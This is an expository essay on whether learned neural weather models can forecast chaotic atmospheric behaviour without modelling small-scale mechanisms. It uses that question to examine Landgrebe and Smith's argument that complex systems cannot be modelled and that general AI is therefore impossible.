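# Can learned predictors match chaotic systems without modelling their underlying mechanisms?

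## Chaos, weather forecasting and learned models

Chaotic systems follow fixed laws but cannot be predicted far ahead, because small errors in our knowledge of their present state grow into large errors in the forecast. The atmosphere is the standard example. Meteorologists have forecast it by computer since 1950, by solving equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. In the past few years they have also used neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. They adjust the numbers until the program can predict the next recorded state of the weather from the current one. These learned models do not solve equations of motion, and the records used to train them leave out individual clouds and gusts. Can such a model match a chaotic system without modelling its underlying mechanisms?

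The answer matters outside meteorology because some philosophers argue that nobody can model chaotic, complex systems well enough for a machine to cope with them, and that general AI (AI that copes with the human world at least as well as people do) is therefore impossible. Weather is a good test of the premise. Nobody disputes that the atmosphere is chaotic, and its motions range in size from dust whirls to jet streams. Forecasters can check each prediction within days and compare it with a strong physics-based forecast. The theory of how far ahead weather can be predicted dates from the 1960s, so nobody shaped it with neural networks in mind. Earlier researchers also considered forecasting from past data alone, by searching the archive for a day like today and seeing what followed, but they were pessimistic. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues,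 2026) cites one estimate that this would require about 10^30 years of records, whereas the learned models that now rival physics-based ones on common scores have about 40 years.

### Sensitive dependence

Imagine two copies of the atmosphere that differ at the start by a small amount δ₀, in wind speed for instance. In a chaotic system the difference grows, on average, like

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a vanishingly small error over a very long time. A deterministic system that stays within bounds is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive. This is sensitive dependence: small errors grow exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on their size. Meteorologists usually quote the doubling time T₂ instead, which for steady growth equals 0.69/λ. To find how long a forecast lasts, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly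 Effects in Turbulence*, ask when the error reaches the largest value the user will tolerate. Written with the doubling time, their formula is

t = T₂ × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days and the user can tolerate an error eight times the initial one, the forecast lasts for three doublings, or six days. If better instruments cut the initial error to a tenth, the tolerable error is 80 times the new initial error. Reaching it takes about 6.3 doublings, so the forecast lasts about 12.6 days, a gain of 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Each further gain of 6.6 days would require another tenfold cut in the initial error, but the formula sets no limit on how long the forecast can last.

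Two days is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, but it is close to the measured doubling times. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982) reviewed earlier estimates: four days in a 1965 model that described the whole atmosphere with 28 numbers, five days in the first global models, and three days in a more detailed model of 1969. He then made his own estimate from the archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each day of a 100-day winter period, ECMWF had kept the forecasts made one to ten days ahead. A one-day and a two-day forecast for the same date amount to two runs of one model from slightly different starting states, so Lorenz could measure how the differences grew without running new forecasts. Small errors doubled in about 2.4 days. Larger ones grew more slowly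 and levelled off at about 110 metres in the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, where two forecasts are no more alike than two states picked at random. The forecast has then reached its predictability horizon, the lead time after which it is no better than knowing the usual weather for the season.

Leonard Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, warns against reading too much into the Lyapunov exponent λ, because it is an average over infinite time for infinitesimally small errors, while real forecasts involve finite times and errors. An error that stays constant half the time and grows fourfold the other half has the same exponent as one that doubles at every step, yet a forecaster who starts in a quiet spell will do well. In Smith's more extreme example, an error halves at nine steps out of ten and grows about half a million times larger at the tenth, which also averages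 out to doubling at every step. Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963 even has regions where every small error shrinks for a while. The doubling-time formula therefore describes average conditions, and chaos by itself does not rule out an accurate forecast on a particular day.

### The butterfly effect

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than sensitive dependence alone implies. In a system with motions of many sizes, smaller errors grow faster, so the forecast period is finite and, in Lorenz's words, "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) traces the phrase "butterfly effect" to a 1972 talk in which Lorenz was describing this result, although popular accounts use the phrase for sensitive dependence, which is a weaker property.

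The reason lies in how quickly eddies of different sizes turn over. In fully developed turbulence the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it needs to turn over, its size divided by its speed, is then proportional to size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3) of the time, or 63%. Valadão and colleagues repeat a classical argument from here: an error that has already ruined the forecast of eddies of one size spoils the eddies of the next size up in roughly one turnover time. Start with an error in the very smallest eddies and add up the steps, beginning with the last and longest, which takes a time T:

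total = T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite value. Suppose the last step takes four days. If observers could remove all error except in eddies three halvings below the largest, three steps would remain and the forecast would last 8.1 days. Observations eight times finer would extend it to 10.1 days, and another eightfold refinement would extend it to 10.6. However fine the observations became, the forecast could not last beyond 10.8 days. Under plain sensitive dependence, each eightfold improvement would add the same amount of time, but here each adds less than the one before. The four-day figure is illustrative, as is Palmer's version of the sum, in which each halving of the model's grid spacing adds half as much time as the one before, and a seven-day forecast can never extend beyond 14 days.

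Lorenz reached this result by a longer route, which Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) reconstruct in *Atmospheric predictability*. He started with an equation for two-dimensional flow and derived the average energy of the errors in each band of eddy sizes, with each band covering eddies half as large as the last. He then recorded when the errors saturated in each band, and found that the intervals shrank by a factor of 2^(−2/3) per band. That factor depends on how steeply the energy of the motion is assumed to fall off towards small sizes. Lorenz assumed a slope of −5/3, the value for three-dimensional turbulence, although his two-dimensional equation would by itself produce a slope of −3 for flow stirred at large scales. If the slope is steeper than −3, the small eddies are too weak to turn over faster than the large ones, so the intervals in the sum stop shrinking and there is no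 barrier to prediction. Leung and colleagues accept the mismatch because earlier work had found that the slope matters much more than the kind of flow. They also acknowledge that the model covers only part of what limits real forecasts.

A more basic difficulty is that real air has a smallest eddy. Below a certain size, viscosity smooths the flow and ordinary exponential growth returns, so making the initial error small enough would still extend the forecast. Leung and colleagues point to a theorem with this consequence for two-dimensional viscous flow, but reply that it helps only a forecaster who resolves the viscous scales, which is practically impossible. Valadão and colleagues put the Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent a flow is, at around a billion or more for an ordinary wind in a layer of air a kilometre deep. By their formula, each extension of the forecast by one turnover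 time of the largest eddies would then require an initial error smaller by a factor of about e^31,600, a number with over 13,000 digits. Long before that, the error would be smaller than the random thermal motion of the air. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, therefore claim the effect only for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the viscous scales, which is the range in which every actual forecast operates. They add that even within this range the effect comes and goes from day to day.

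None of this depends on whether a real butterfly can affect distant weather. In *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that molecular friction would damp out the flap of a butterfly's wings before it could reach Texas. In a simplified model of turbulence, Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance below the viscous scale first shrinks, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and later grows exponentially, unless it has already become too small to distinguish from thermal noise.

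Even a short forecast therefore has a minimum error. Lorenz (1975) estimates in *Climatic Predictability* that errors in the small scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day, and that after about a day they have produced errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large scales. These large-scale errors then double every three days, just as they would if they had been present from the start. Halving the observation errors extends the forecast range by less than one doubling time, because the models used to calculate the doubling times did not include thunderstorms.

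### Physics-based forecasting

ECMWF runs the physics-based model that researchers most often use as a standard of comparison, and upgrades it about once a year. A forecast begins with scattered, imperfect observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, but the model needs a value for every variable at every grid point. Forecasters therefore blend the observations with a recent forecast for the same moment, a step called data assimilation. Where observations are sparse, as they were over much of the southern hemisphere in 1982, the blend relies more on the earlier forecast.

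The result is a starting state that gives the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure throughout the atmosphere. The program then applies Newton's laws of motion and the laws of thermodynamics, which ECMWF's *Chaos and weather prediction* (2002) gives as the equations for the system. It computes how every value changes over a short time step, then uses the new values to compute the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day.

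In 2024 the gridboxes of the best global models were about 10 kilometres wide, according to Palmer, and such models treat the air inside each box as uniform. Many clouds and all gusts are smaller than that, but they still heat, moisten and slow the air around them. Modellers therefore add parameterizations, rules that give the average effect of these small features on the larger flow without representing the features themselves. A parameterization of clouds might take the temperature and humidity of a gridbox and return the rain and heating expected there. This works if small motions adjust quickly to large ones. Lorenz thought that assumption reasonable for turbulence near the ground, which settles within a few hours of a change in the wind. He doubted it for large storms, which need a day or two, by which time the wind has usually changed again. Palmer also objects that the butterfly effect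 leaves no consistent way to write parameterizations as fixed formulas. Since 1999 forecasters have increasingly added random numbers to these rules.

Because the starting state is uncertain, forecasters run the model many times, typically about 50, from slightly different states. This set of runs, called an ensemble, helps them judge how predictable the atmosphere is, which Smith points out varies from day to day. If the runs stay close together, the atmosphere is predictable and forecasters can trust the forecast. If 35 of the 50 runs produce rain, they can announce a 70% chance of it.

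### Learned weather models

A learned weather model replaces the equations, the short time steps and the parameterizations with one fitted function. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write it as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

where x is the state of the global atmosphere, NN is the neural network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. In training, researchers give the network a recorded state, compare its output with the state recorded Δt later, and change its parameters slightly so as to shrink the difference. They repeat this across the whole archive, many times over. To forecast further ahead than one step they feed the network's output back in as its next input. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps is 40 passes through the same function.

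The archive is nearly always ERA5, the European reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which gives a complete global state for every hour, even where nobody was measuring. ERA5's model has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres and uses parameterizations for everything smaller. Learned models commonly use about 40 years of ERA5 data.

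*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) describes a small version of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Each state consists of six variables, such as temperature and wind, at 13 heights, plus four surface variables and rainfall, at every degree of latitude and longitude, or about five million numbers in total. The network has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, which at four states a day contain only about 54,000 examples of one state following another.

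What a network learns depends heavily on how its trainers score the difference between its output and the record. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual score, mean squared error. Suppose a storm may pass either north or south of a city. Forecasting a sharp storm on the wrong track adds error both where the storm was forecast and where it actually went. Forecasting the average of the two outcomes, a broad smear over both tracks, gives the lowest expected error. A network trained this way therefore tends to place large weather systems well and blur small, violent ones. Researchers have responded with probabilistic models, which receive a different random input on each run and return a different, sharper forecast each time, so many runs from one starting state form an ensemble.

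Learned models still depend on physics-based ones. Beucler and colleagues note that physics-based models generally supply the starting states and the reanalyses used for training and checking, and that even systems that work directly from observations use products that incorporate physical modelling. The learned forecasting program solves no physical equations itself, but its training data came from a program that does.

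### Skill, coarse-graining and unfamiliar weather

Comparing the two kinds of model requires a score. A plain correlation between forecast and observed maps would be high for any forecast that has summer warmer than winter, so it would overstate every model's skill. ECMWF (2015) describes the established solution, which is to subtract the climate average c for the place and season from both the forecast f and the observation o, and then correlate the differences.

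ACC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²]

The anomaly correlation measures how well a forecast's departures from normal match the observed ones. It is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for a forecast with no skill and −1 for one that has every departure the wrong way round. As a rule of thumb, ECMWF's user guide says that the forecast positions of highs, lows and fronts are no longer useful below 0.6, and researchers commonly report the day on which a model's score falls below that value. They often calculate the score for the height of the 500-millibar surface, about five and a half kilometres up, where the large-scale flow shows clearly.

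The other common score is the root-mean-square error, the typical size of the miss. It rewards the same blurring that the training does. Lorenz complained in 1982, long before anyone trained a network on global weather, that correcting a model to give its storms realistic strength could make its error worse. Smith observes that a least-squares criterion can even reject the model that generated the data. Good scores of this kind are stronger evidence about large-scale weather than about whether a model's weather looks realistic.

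The scores also give little information about anything absent from the data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use the term coarse-graining for any filtering that removes small scales or fast changes, or leaves out some variables. ERA5 is coarse-grained in all these ways, and a learned model that forecasts in steps of 6 or 24 hours coarsens it further, because a thunderstorm can form and die between steps. Such a model therefore has no data on the small, fast scales at which, according to Lorenz, errors grow fastest.

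Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in the training data. In weather, these are mainly record-breaking events, such as a storm stronger than any since 1979. The problem is wider for climate, because climate projections estimate how the statistics of weather would change under conditions that have no record, such as much higher levels of carbon dioxide. Physics-based models have a similar weakness. Lorenz warned in 1975 that a parameterization that fits the data well may become quite poor outside the range of those data. His example was a formula for how much sunlight the Earth reflects at a given temperature. Modellers were using such formulas to study the ice ages, although every standard observation behind them came from a warm period between ice ages.

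## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled and general AI is therefore impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, however fast computers become, because nobody can model complex systems well enough to build it. They hold that nobody will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone a person. They do praise AI's successes in text translation and image recognition, and Landgrebe founded the German company Cognotekt, which supplies AI systems to insurers and other firms.

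*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) made a shorter case, based on thermodynamics and mathematics, before the book appeared. The book's second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) kept the core argument and added a chapter on the status of physics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) restated the argument, relying more on the statistics of learning from past data.

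### From general AI to a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in the book's foreword. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. General AI requires technology at least as intelligent as human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, we need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
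4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software, and general AI is impossible.

The sixth step follows from the first five, and the first follows from their definition of general AI. They defend the second by rejecting other routes, such as an artificial intelligence that works on different principles from ours. Critics including Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, deny that a machine must copy the brain to match what it does.

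The third step comes from their view of what science can offer. We can describe how a parrot forages in plain English, but explaining its behaviour takes more, and predicting it takes a causal model, which has to be mathematical. A computer can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without a model the computer has nothing to run. The fifth step draws on biology. Ragnar Fjelland's sympathetic account, *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), repeats their example of the archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. Biologists have models of some small subsystems of living things, but no mathematical model of even an organism this primitive.

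The weather is relevant to the fourth step because that step covers complex systems of every kind. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that for most natural processes we cannot "write down or automatically generate equations" that describe, explain or predict them accurately. Training a neural network on weather records is a way of generating equations automatically, so their claim covers learned weather models too. We cannot learn from the weather, however, whether general AI requires an emulated brain or whether the brain is a complex system.

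### Seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour we can predict with the equations of physics and the rules of logic. A system can be complicated without being complex in their sense. A computer chip has billions of parts, but it is a logic system because engineers designed it to behave predictably. Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) lists the book's seven marks of a complex system. Some of the examples below are added for illustration.

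1. Evolutionary character: parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear. A language gains and loses words, and its speakers invent new ways of using them.
2. Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of part play different roles. In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the molecule ATP to a protein, and none of the three could take another's place. Mass and velocity, by contrast, are enough to describe the interactions in a Newtonian system.
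3. Force overlay: several of the four fundamental forces of physics act together. Gravity pulls a raindrop down while electromagnetic forces between its molecules hold it together.
4. Non-ergodic behaviour: averages over all the states a system could be in do not tell us what one particular system will do. A gambler can go broke in a game that pays well on average.
5. Drivenness: a supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Sunlight does this for the atmosphere, and food does it for an animal.
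6. Context dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so do the states open to it. In conversation, the right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party.
7. Chaos: sensitive dependence on the starting state, as in the weather.

According to Simon, biological systems generally have all seven marks. The atmosphere clearly has several, but it fits the first less well. Although clouds and storms come and go, they consist of the same air and water, which follow the same laws every year. The atmosphere may therefore be easier to model than a brain or a conversation.

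Landgrebe and Smith make no exception for it, however. In 2026 they wrote that complex systems include "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature". Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already named the global climate system, along with the human brain, as a source of processes that cannot be modelled mathematically, on the grounds that such processes lack the Markov property. A process has this property if the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state, not on its earlier history. In the book they add that the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than the one or two steps just before, but the small version of GraphCast predicts the weather from exactly two steps.

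### Adequate and synoptic models

The fourth step is the claim that complex systems have no models that are both adequate and synoptic, though they may have other models. In the definition that Simon quotes, a model is adequate relative to a set of requirements if we can use it to build something that meets them all. The model can have errors as long as they do not matter for the purpose. A tide table that is a few centimetres out is adequate for a harbour master but perhaps not for a physicist testing a theory of tides.

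A synoptic model is one that we can use to engineer or emulate a system or one of its components. In practice Landgrebe and Smith reserve their claim of impossibility for models of a complex system's total behaviour, and accept that partial models exist. (Meteorologists use "synoptic" differently, for weather on the scale of highs and lows.)

They set a high standard for general AI. A machine that replaced people at complex tasks in natural surroundings would have to predict what happens there, and they say "inexact predictions" are insufficient for this. Rapaport replies that human predictions are inexact too. A model can be adequate for one job and useless for another, so judging it depends on the requirements. For weather forecasts, the usual skill scores can serve as the requirements.

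Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program could meet the standard. Every program a computer can run combines basic operations that logicians defined in the 1930s. They infer that a computable model is always a model of a logic system, even when someone uses it to approximate a complex system. Simon objects that this confuses the computer with the thing it models. A computer running a weather forecast follows strict rules at every step, but that doesn't mean the forecast can only describe something equally orderly.

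Most of their case for the fourth step is less abstract. In the book, they go through the available kinds of mathematical model, including neural networks, models of evolution and models based on entropy, and argue that each fails for complex systems.

### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. Something is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. Their example is the scallop theorem, about swimming in very viscous fluids, but they state it too broadly, as if nothing could swim in them. The theorem rules out only swimming with strokes that look the same when played backwards, like the opening and closing of a scallop's shell. Bacteria can swim in such fluids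 by rotating a corkscrew-shaped tail.

They mainly mean that general AI is mathematically impossible, which is to say that mathematics itself rules out a solution, so better data, computers or brains would not help. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that making general AI possible would require a mathematical discovery even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed one. Rapaport replies that this shows at most what we cannot do with the mathematics we have.

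Landgrebe and Smith give two examples of mathematical impossibility, which have different implications for weather forecasting. The first is the halting problem. No program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The second is the n-body problem of working out how several bodies move under one another's gravity. In this case, only a general formula of the usual kind is impossible. Astronomers can still compute the motion in small steps, and Simon points out that NASA has steered a spacecraft into an asteroid to change the asteroid's course. Weather forecasters also compute in small steps, so to rule out an adequate forecast, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that approximations fail too.

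### Turbulence and the weather forecast

Landgrebe and Smith assume that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but claim that the mathematics is too hard for us to use those laws to analyse how such systems behave. Turbulence is a good example, because physicists have long had equations for the flow of fluids. In 1941 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published two papers that raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but Landgrebe and Smith say researchers later had to give up these hopes.

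Kolmogorov's work partly succeeded. It produced the cube-root rule for eddy speeds used in the classical argument for the butterfly effect. But this rule describes the average behaviour of many eddies, so forecasters cannot use it to predict where the next gust will strike. Landgrebe and Smith also regard turbulence as part of the problem of modelling the brain, because it occurs in the blood vessels that supply the neurons.

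Landgrebe and Smith (2023) wrote *Why machines do not understand* in reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who had argued that machines can understand language. They say that machines can at best partially emulate complex systems such as the human mind and body, in the same way that a forecast partially emulates the actual weather. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature and wind over Europe reproduces only a small part of what the atmosphere will do. The 2026 paper contains a similar concession, that mathematics can model complex systems "only partially, approximately, and for limited purposes".

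Useful weather forecasts therefore do not refute the argument, and Landgrebe and Smith knew about them when they made it. The open question is how much a partial emulation must do to count as adequate.

### Ergodicity and learning from the past

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith put non-ergodicity at the centre of the argument. They define ergodicity for a system with a set of possible states, a rule T that moves it from one state to the next, and a probability for each collection of states, which T must leave unchanged. A collection of states is invariant if the system can neither enter nor leave it. The system is ergodic if every invariant collection has probability 0 or 1, so the system's states do not divide into separate regions that it can never cross between.

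The American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows for averages. Let f be something we can measure, such as temperature, and let x be the starting state. In an ergodic system, for almost every starting state,

[f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿx)] / n → E[f] as n grows

The left side is the average over one history of the system and the right side is the average over all its possible states. If the atmosphere is ergodic, a long enough record of one planet's weather will contain the statistics of all the weather that planet can have. This matters for learned weather models because ERA5 records only one history.

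The equality can fail, for example, when someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin and then tosses the chosen coin forever. Averaged over the two possible histories, half the tosses come up heads. But within a single history, either every toss comes up heads or every toss comes up tails, so a person who saw only one history would learn nothing about the other.

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics as an example. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.949 per round, so this player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with €100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about €13,000 because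 a few players make enormous fortunes, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents.

The gamble is easy to model, since its rules never change and anyone can calculate both kinds of growth. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack the recurrent patterns that would make them regular. The gamble still shows that a correct average can mislead almost everyone who relies on it.

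Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on recorded examples, but users care about its expected error on new cases. Statistical theory connects the two only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. They argue that this condition fails in a non-ergodic world, so a small training error does not guarantee future performance. They say this gap between training and use will always exist for human intelligence and its surroundings. An anonymous review in Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review* (2023), quotes the book's version of the point, that complex systems produce data from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

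Such a gap opens only if the system moves into states that its past did not contain. Non-ergodicity in the formal sense does not guarantee this. The two-headed coin is a non-ergodic process, yet someone who has watched it for a year and predicts heads will be right next year too. The evolutionary character of complex systems would meet the condition, since a system that keeps gaining new parts and new kinds of behaviour will keep entering new states. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about novelty. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's view of intelligence as the human brain's ability to respond adequately to a new situation without any preparation.

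### Universal approximation and simulated physics

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any positive margin of error, there is a neural network with a single hidden layer that stays within that margin everywhere in the region, provided that its units apply a suitable non-linear function. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it as closely as we like.

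Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but argue that it does not show that a network can learn to model a complex system. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find it. It also applies to a fixed region of inputs, while the inputs from a complex system keep shifting. Finally, it assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that non-ergodic systems have one.

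The first two points apply to the weather as much as to conversation. The small version of GraphCast has far more parameters than it had training examples, and a warming climate shifts the inputs. The doubt about a stable function is weaker for the weather, because the laws that determine each complete state of the atmosphere from the one before do not change.

A second objection comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that modern physics does not support it. They add that a simulation would need the brain's exact equations and starting state, which nobody can obtain because the brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles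 and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict the open world around it.

In this reply, Landgrebe and Smith concede that a complex system might be perfectly computable if we knew its equations and its starting state. They are materialists about the mind, but they deny that anyone could ever obtain the model. Weather forecasters already have part of what Landgrebe and Smith say we lack for the brain, namely workable equations for the large motions and an imperfect estimate of the starting state. Learned models let us test whether past data can replace the equations.

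### What the argument predicts for learned weather models

Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss learned weather models in the 2026 paper. The machine-learning evidence they examine there is language models' scores on standard tests, which they dismiss as unreliable. Their general claims still have consequences for forecasting, which depend on how literally we take the claims.

In their most sweeping claim, which Rapaport quotes from the book, they write that measurements of a complex system yield "data to which no predictive model can be made to fit". Taken literally, this would rule out tomorrow's weather forecast, whether it came from a network or from equations. It also conflicts with their own description of forecasts as partial emulations. The more defensible claim is that models of complex systems work for limited purposes and fail beyond them. That claim is consistent with a learned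 model forecasting large-scale weather well for a few days.

Landgrebe and Smith also imply a limit on what learning can add. They call it naïve to expect neural networks to handle the observable output of complex systems in ways that go "beyond what is possible for traditional mathematical models". They attribute AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players to the game's fixed rules and comparatively few dimensions. The atmosphere has far more dimensions, and the training data leave out its small scales. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, a network trained on such data should at best approach the accuracy of physics-based models. A network that clearly outperformed those models would count against this part of their view.

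The argument's most specific prediction concerns weather unlike the training data. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a trained model applied to data from a different distribution "will compute undesired outputs". A learned weather model should therefore do well on ordinary days and fail on a storm stronger than any in its record, or in a climate warmer than any in that record. The later argument from ergodicity supports only the weaker claim that success is not guaranteed. It does not establish how large the errors will be, which forecasters can measure.

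## The case that predictors can do without the small scales, and the case that they only extend past correlations

A learned weather model might forecast well for two different reasons. The large motions of the atmosphere may obey approximate laws of their own, which a network can learn without data on the small ones. Or the network may only have found patterns that held throughout the record, and keeps applying them whether or not they still hold. Both explanations are consistent with good forecasts on ordinary days, but they imply different outcomes when conditions change, which is where Landgrebe and Smith expect trained models to fail.

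### Laws for the large scales alone

In the 1960s the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out what happens to a system's equations when we stop tracking some of its variables. Gottwald, Crommelin and Franzke (2016), in *Stochastic Climate Theory*, illustrate the method with an example of Zwanzig's that has just two variables. We want to forecast x and we drop y. We could think of x as the strength of a large-scale wind and y as thunderstorm activity. Each influences the other:

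dx/dt = ax + by

dy/dt = cx − ky

The number k is the rate at which y dies away when nothing feeds it. Solving the equation for y and substituting the answer into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = a x(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) x(t − s) ds + b e^(−kt) y(0)

This is exact. We no longer have to follow y, but the change in x now depends on both the present and past values of x, and on the unknown initial value of y.

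How far back the past matters depends on k. Suppose k is 2 per hour. The value of x an hour ago then counts for 14% as much as its present value, and the value three hours ago for about 0.25%. If x barely changes in three hours, we can treat it as constant inside the integral, which comes to x/k. By then the starting value of y has faded too, and what remains is

dx/dt ≈ (a + bc/k) x

This is a law for x alone. The average effect of the thunderstorms is now part of a single number, as in a parameterization. Someone with only records of x could estimate that number without knowing that thunderstorms exist. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that neural weather models similarly learn the averaged effects of small, fast motions "implicitly", without representing the motions themselves.

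Mori and Zwanzig's result also covers nonlinear equations with any number of variables. Its general shape is

dx/dt = f(x(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(x(t − s), s) ds + n(t)

Here x is the variables we keep, f depends only on their present state, K sets how strongly each past state counts, and n is a noise-like term that comes from the variables we dropped. *Derivation of Delay Equation Climate Models Using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2019) points out that n represents real noise only if the dropped variables are chaotic on their own. In the two-variable example, n fades over time.

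Rewriting the equations this way saves no work. *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that calculating the memory and the noise requires solving equations for the dropped variables, and *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) calls the full solution "practically inaccessible". The result is useful because it shows that the memory and the noise must be small, or at least simple, before the large scales can have a usable law.

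### When memory and noise are small

Gottwald and colleagues describe two favourable situations. In one, the dropped variables change much faster than the ones we keep. While the slow variables move a little, the fast ones push them in many unrelated directions, and most of the pushing cancels out. A hundred equal pushes, each randomly forwards or backwards, typically add up to about ten pushes' worth, whereas a steady average push adds up a hundredfold. In the other, very many dropped variables each have only a weak influence, so many unrelated events must accumulate before they make a difference.

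Both arguments are exact only with an infinite gap in speed or infinitely many variables, and no real system has either. The atmosphere has no obvious gap in speed. Eddies turn over only gradually faster as they get smaller, so the largest eddies missing from the data are nearly as slow as the smallest ones in it. Ghil and Lucarini, in *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), note that assuming a short memory is equivalent to assuming a fairly large separation of scales. Climate modellers who use these methods usually leave the memory out anyway, according to *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science*.

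Sometimes they cannot. *Derivation of Delay Equation Climate Models* applies the method to El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. With some approximations, the memory reduces to a single delay, so the rate of change depends on the present state and the state a fixed time earlier. This kind of memory is not a major obstacle for a learned model, because its designers can supply earlier states as extra inputs, as they do for the small version of GraphCast.

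Noise is harder to deal with. Brolly (2026) proves in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* that deterministic models lose natural variability when researchers train them to match a chaotic system's path over several steps. Brolly concludes that randomness is "structurally required" for skilful forecasts and realistic long-term behaviour in coarse-grained chaotic systems. If so, no law for the large scales can determine a single future from the variables in the data. At best, a law can give the probabilities of different futures, which probabilistic weather models are designed to estimate.

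The small scales can still matter. Gottwald and colleagues cite work by Dawson and Palmer in which ECMWF's model produced unrealistic large-scale weather patterns because it did not resolve small-scale processes well enough.

### Recovering missing variables from the past

A theorem that the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981 suggests another way to make up for missing variables. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing shows where it is but not which way it is moving. Two photographs in quick succession show both. Takens proved that something similar works for deterministic systems in general. Measure one quantity u at regular intervals τ and list its recent values:

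u(t), u(t − τ), u(t − 2τ), …, u(t − (m − 1)τ)

Suppose the system has settled onto an attractor, a set of states whose dimension D is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to specify a state in it. For almost any smooth measurement u, a list of more than 2D successive values of u identifies the complete state. In principle, a long enough history of the variables we keep can therefore replace the ones we dropped, with no noise left over.

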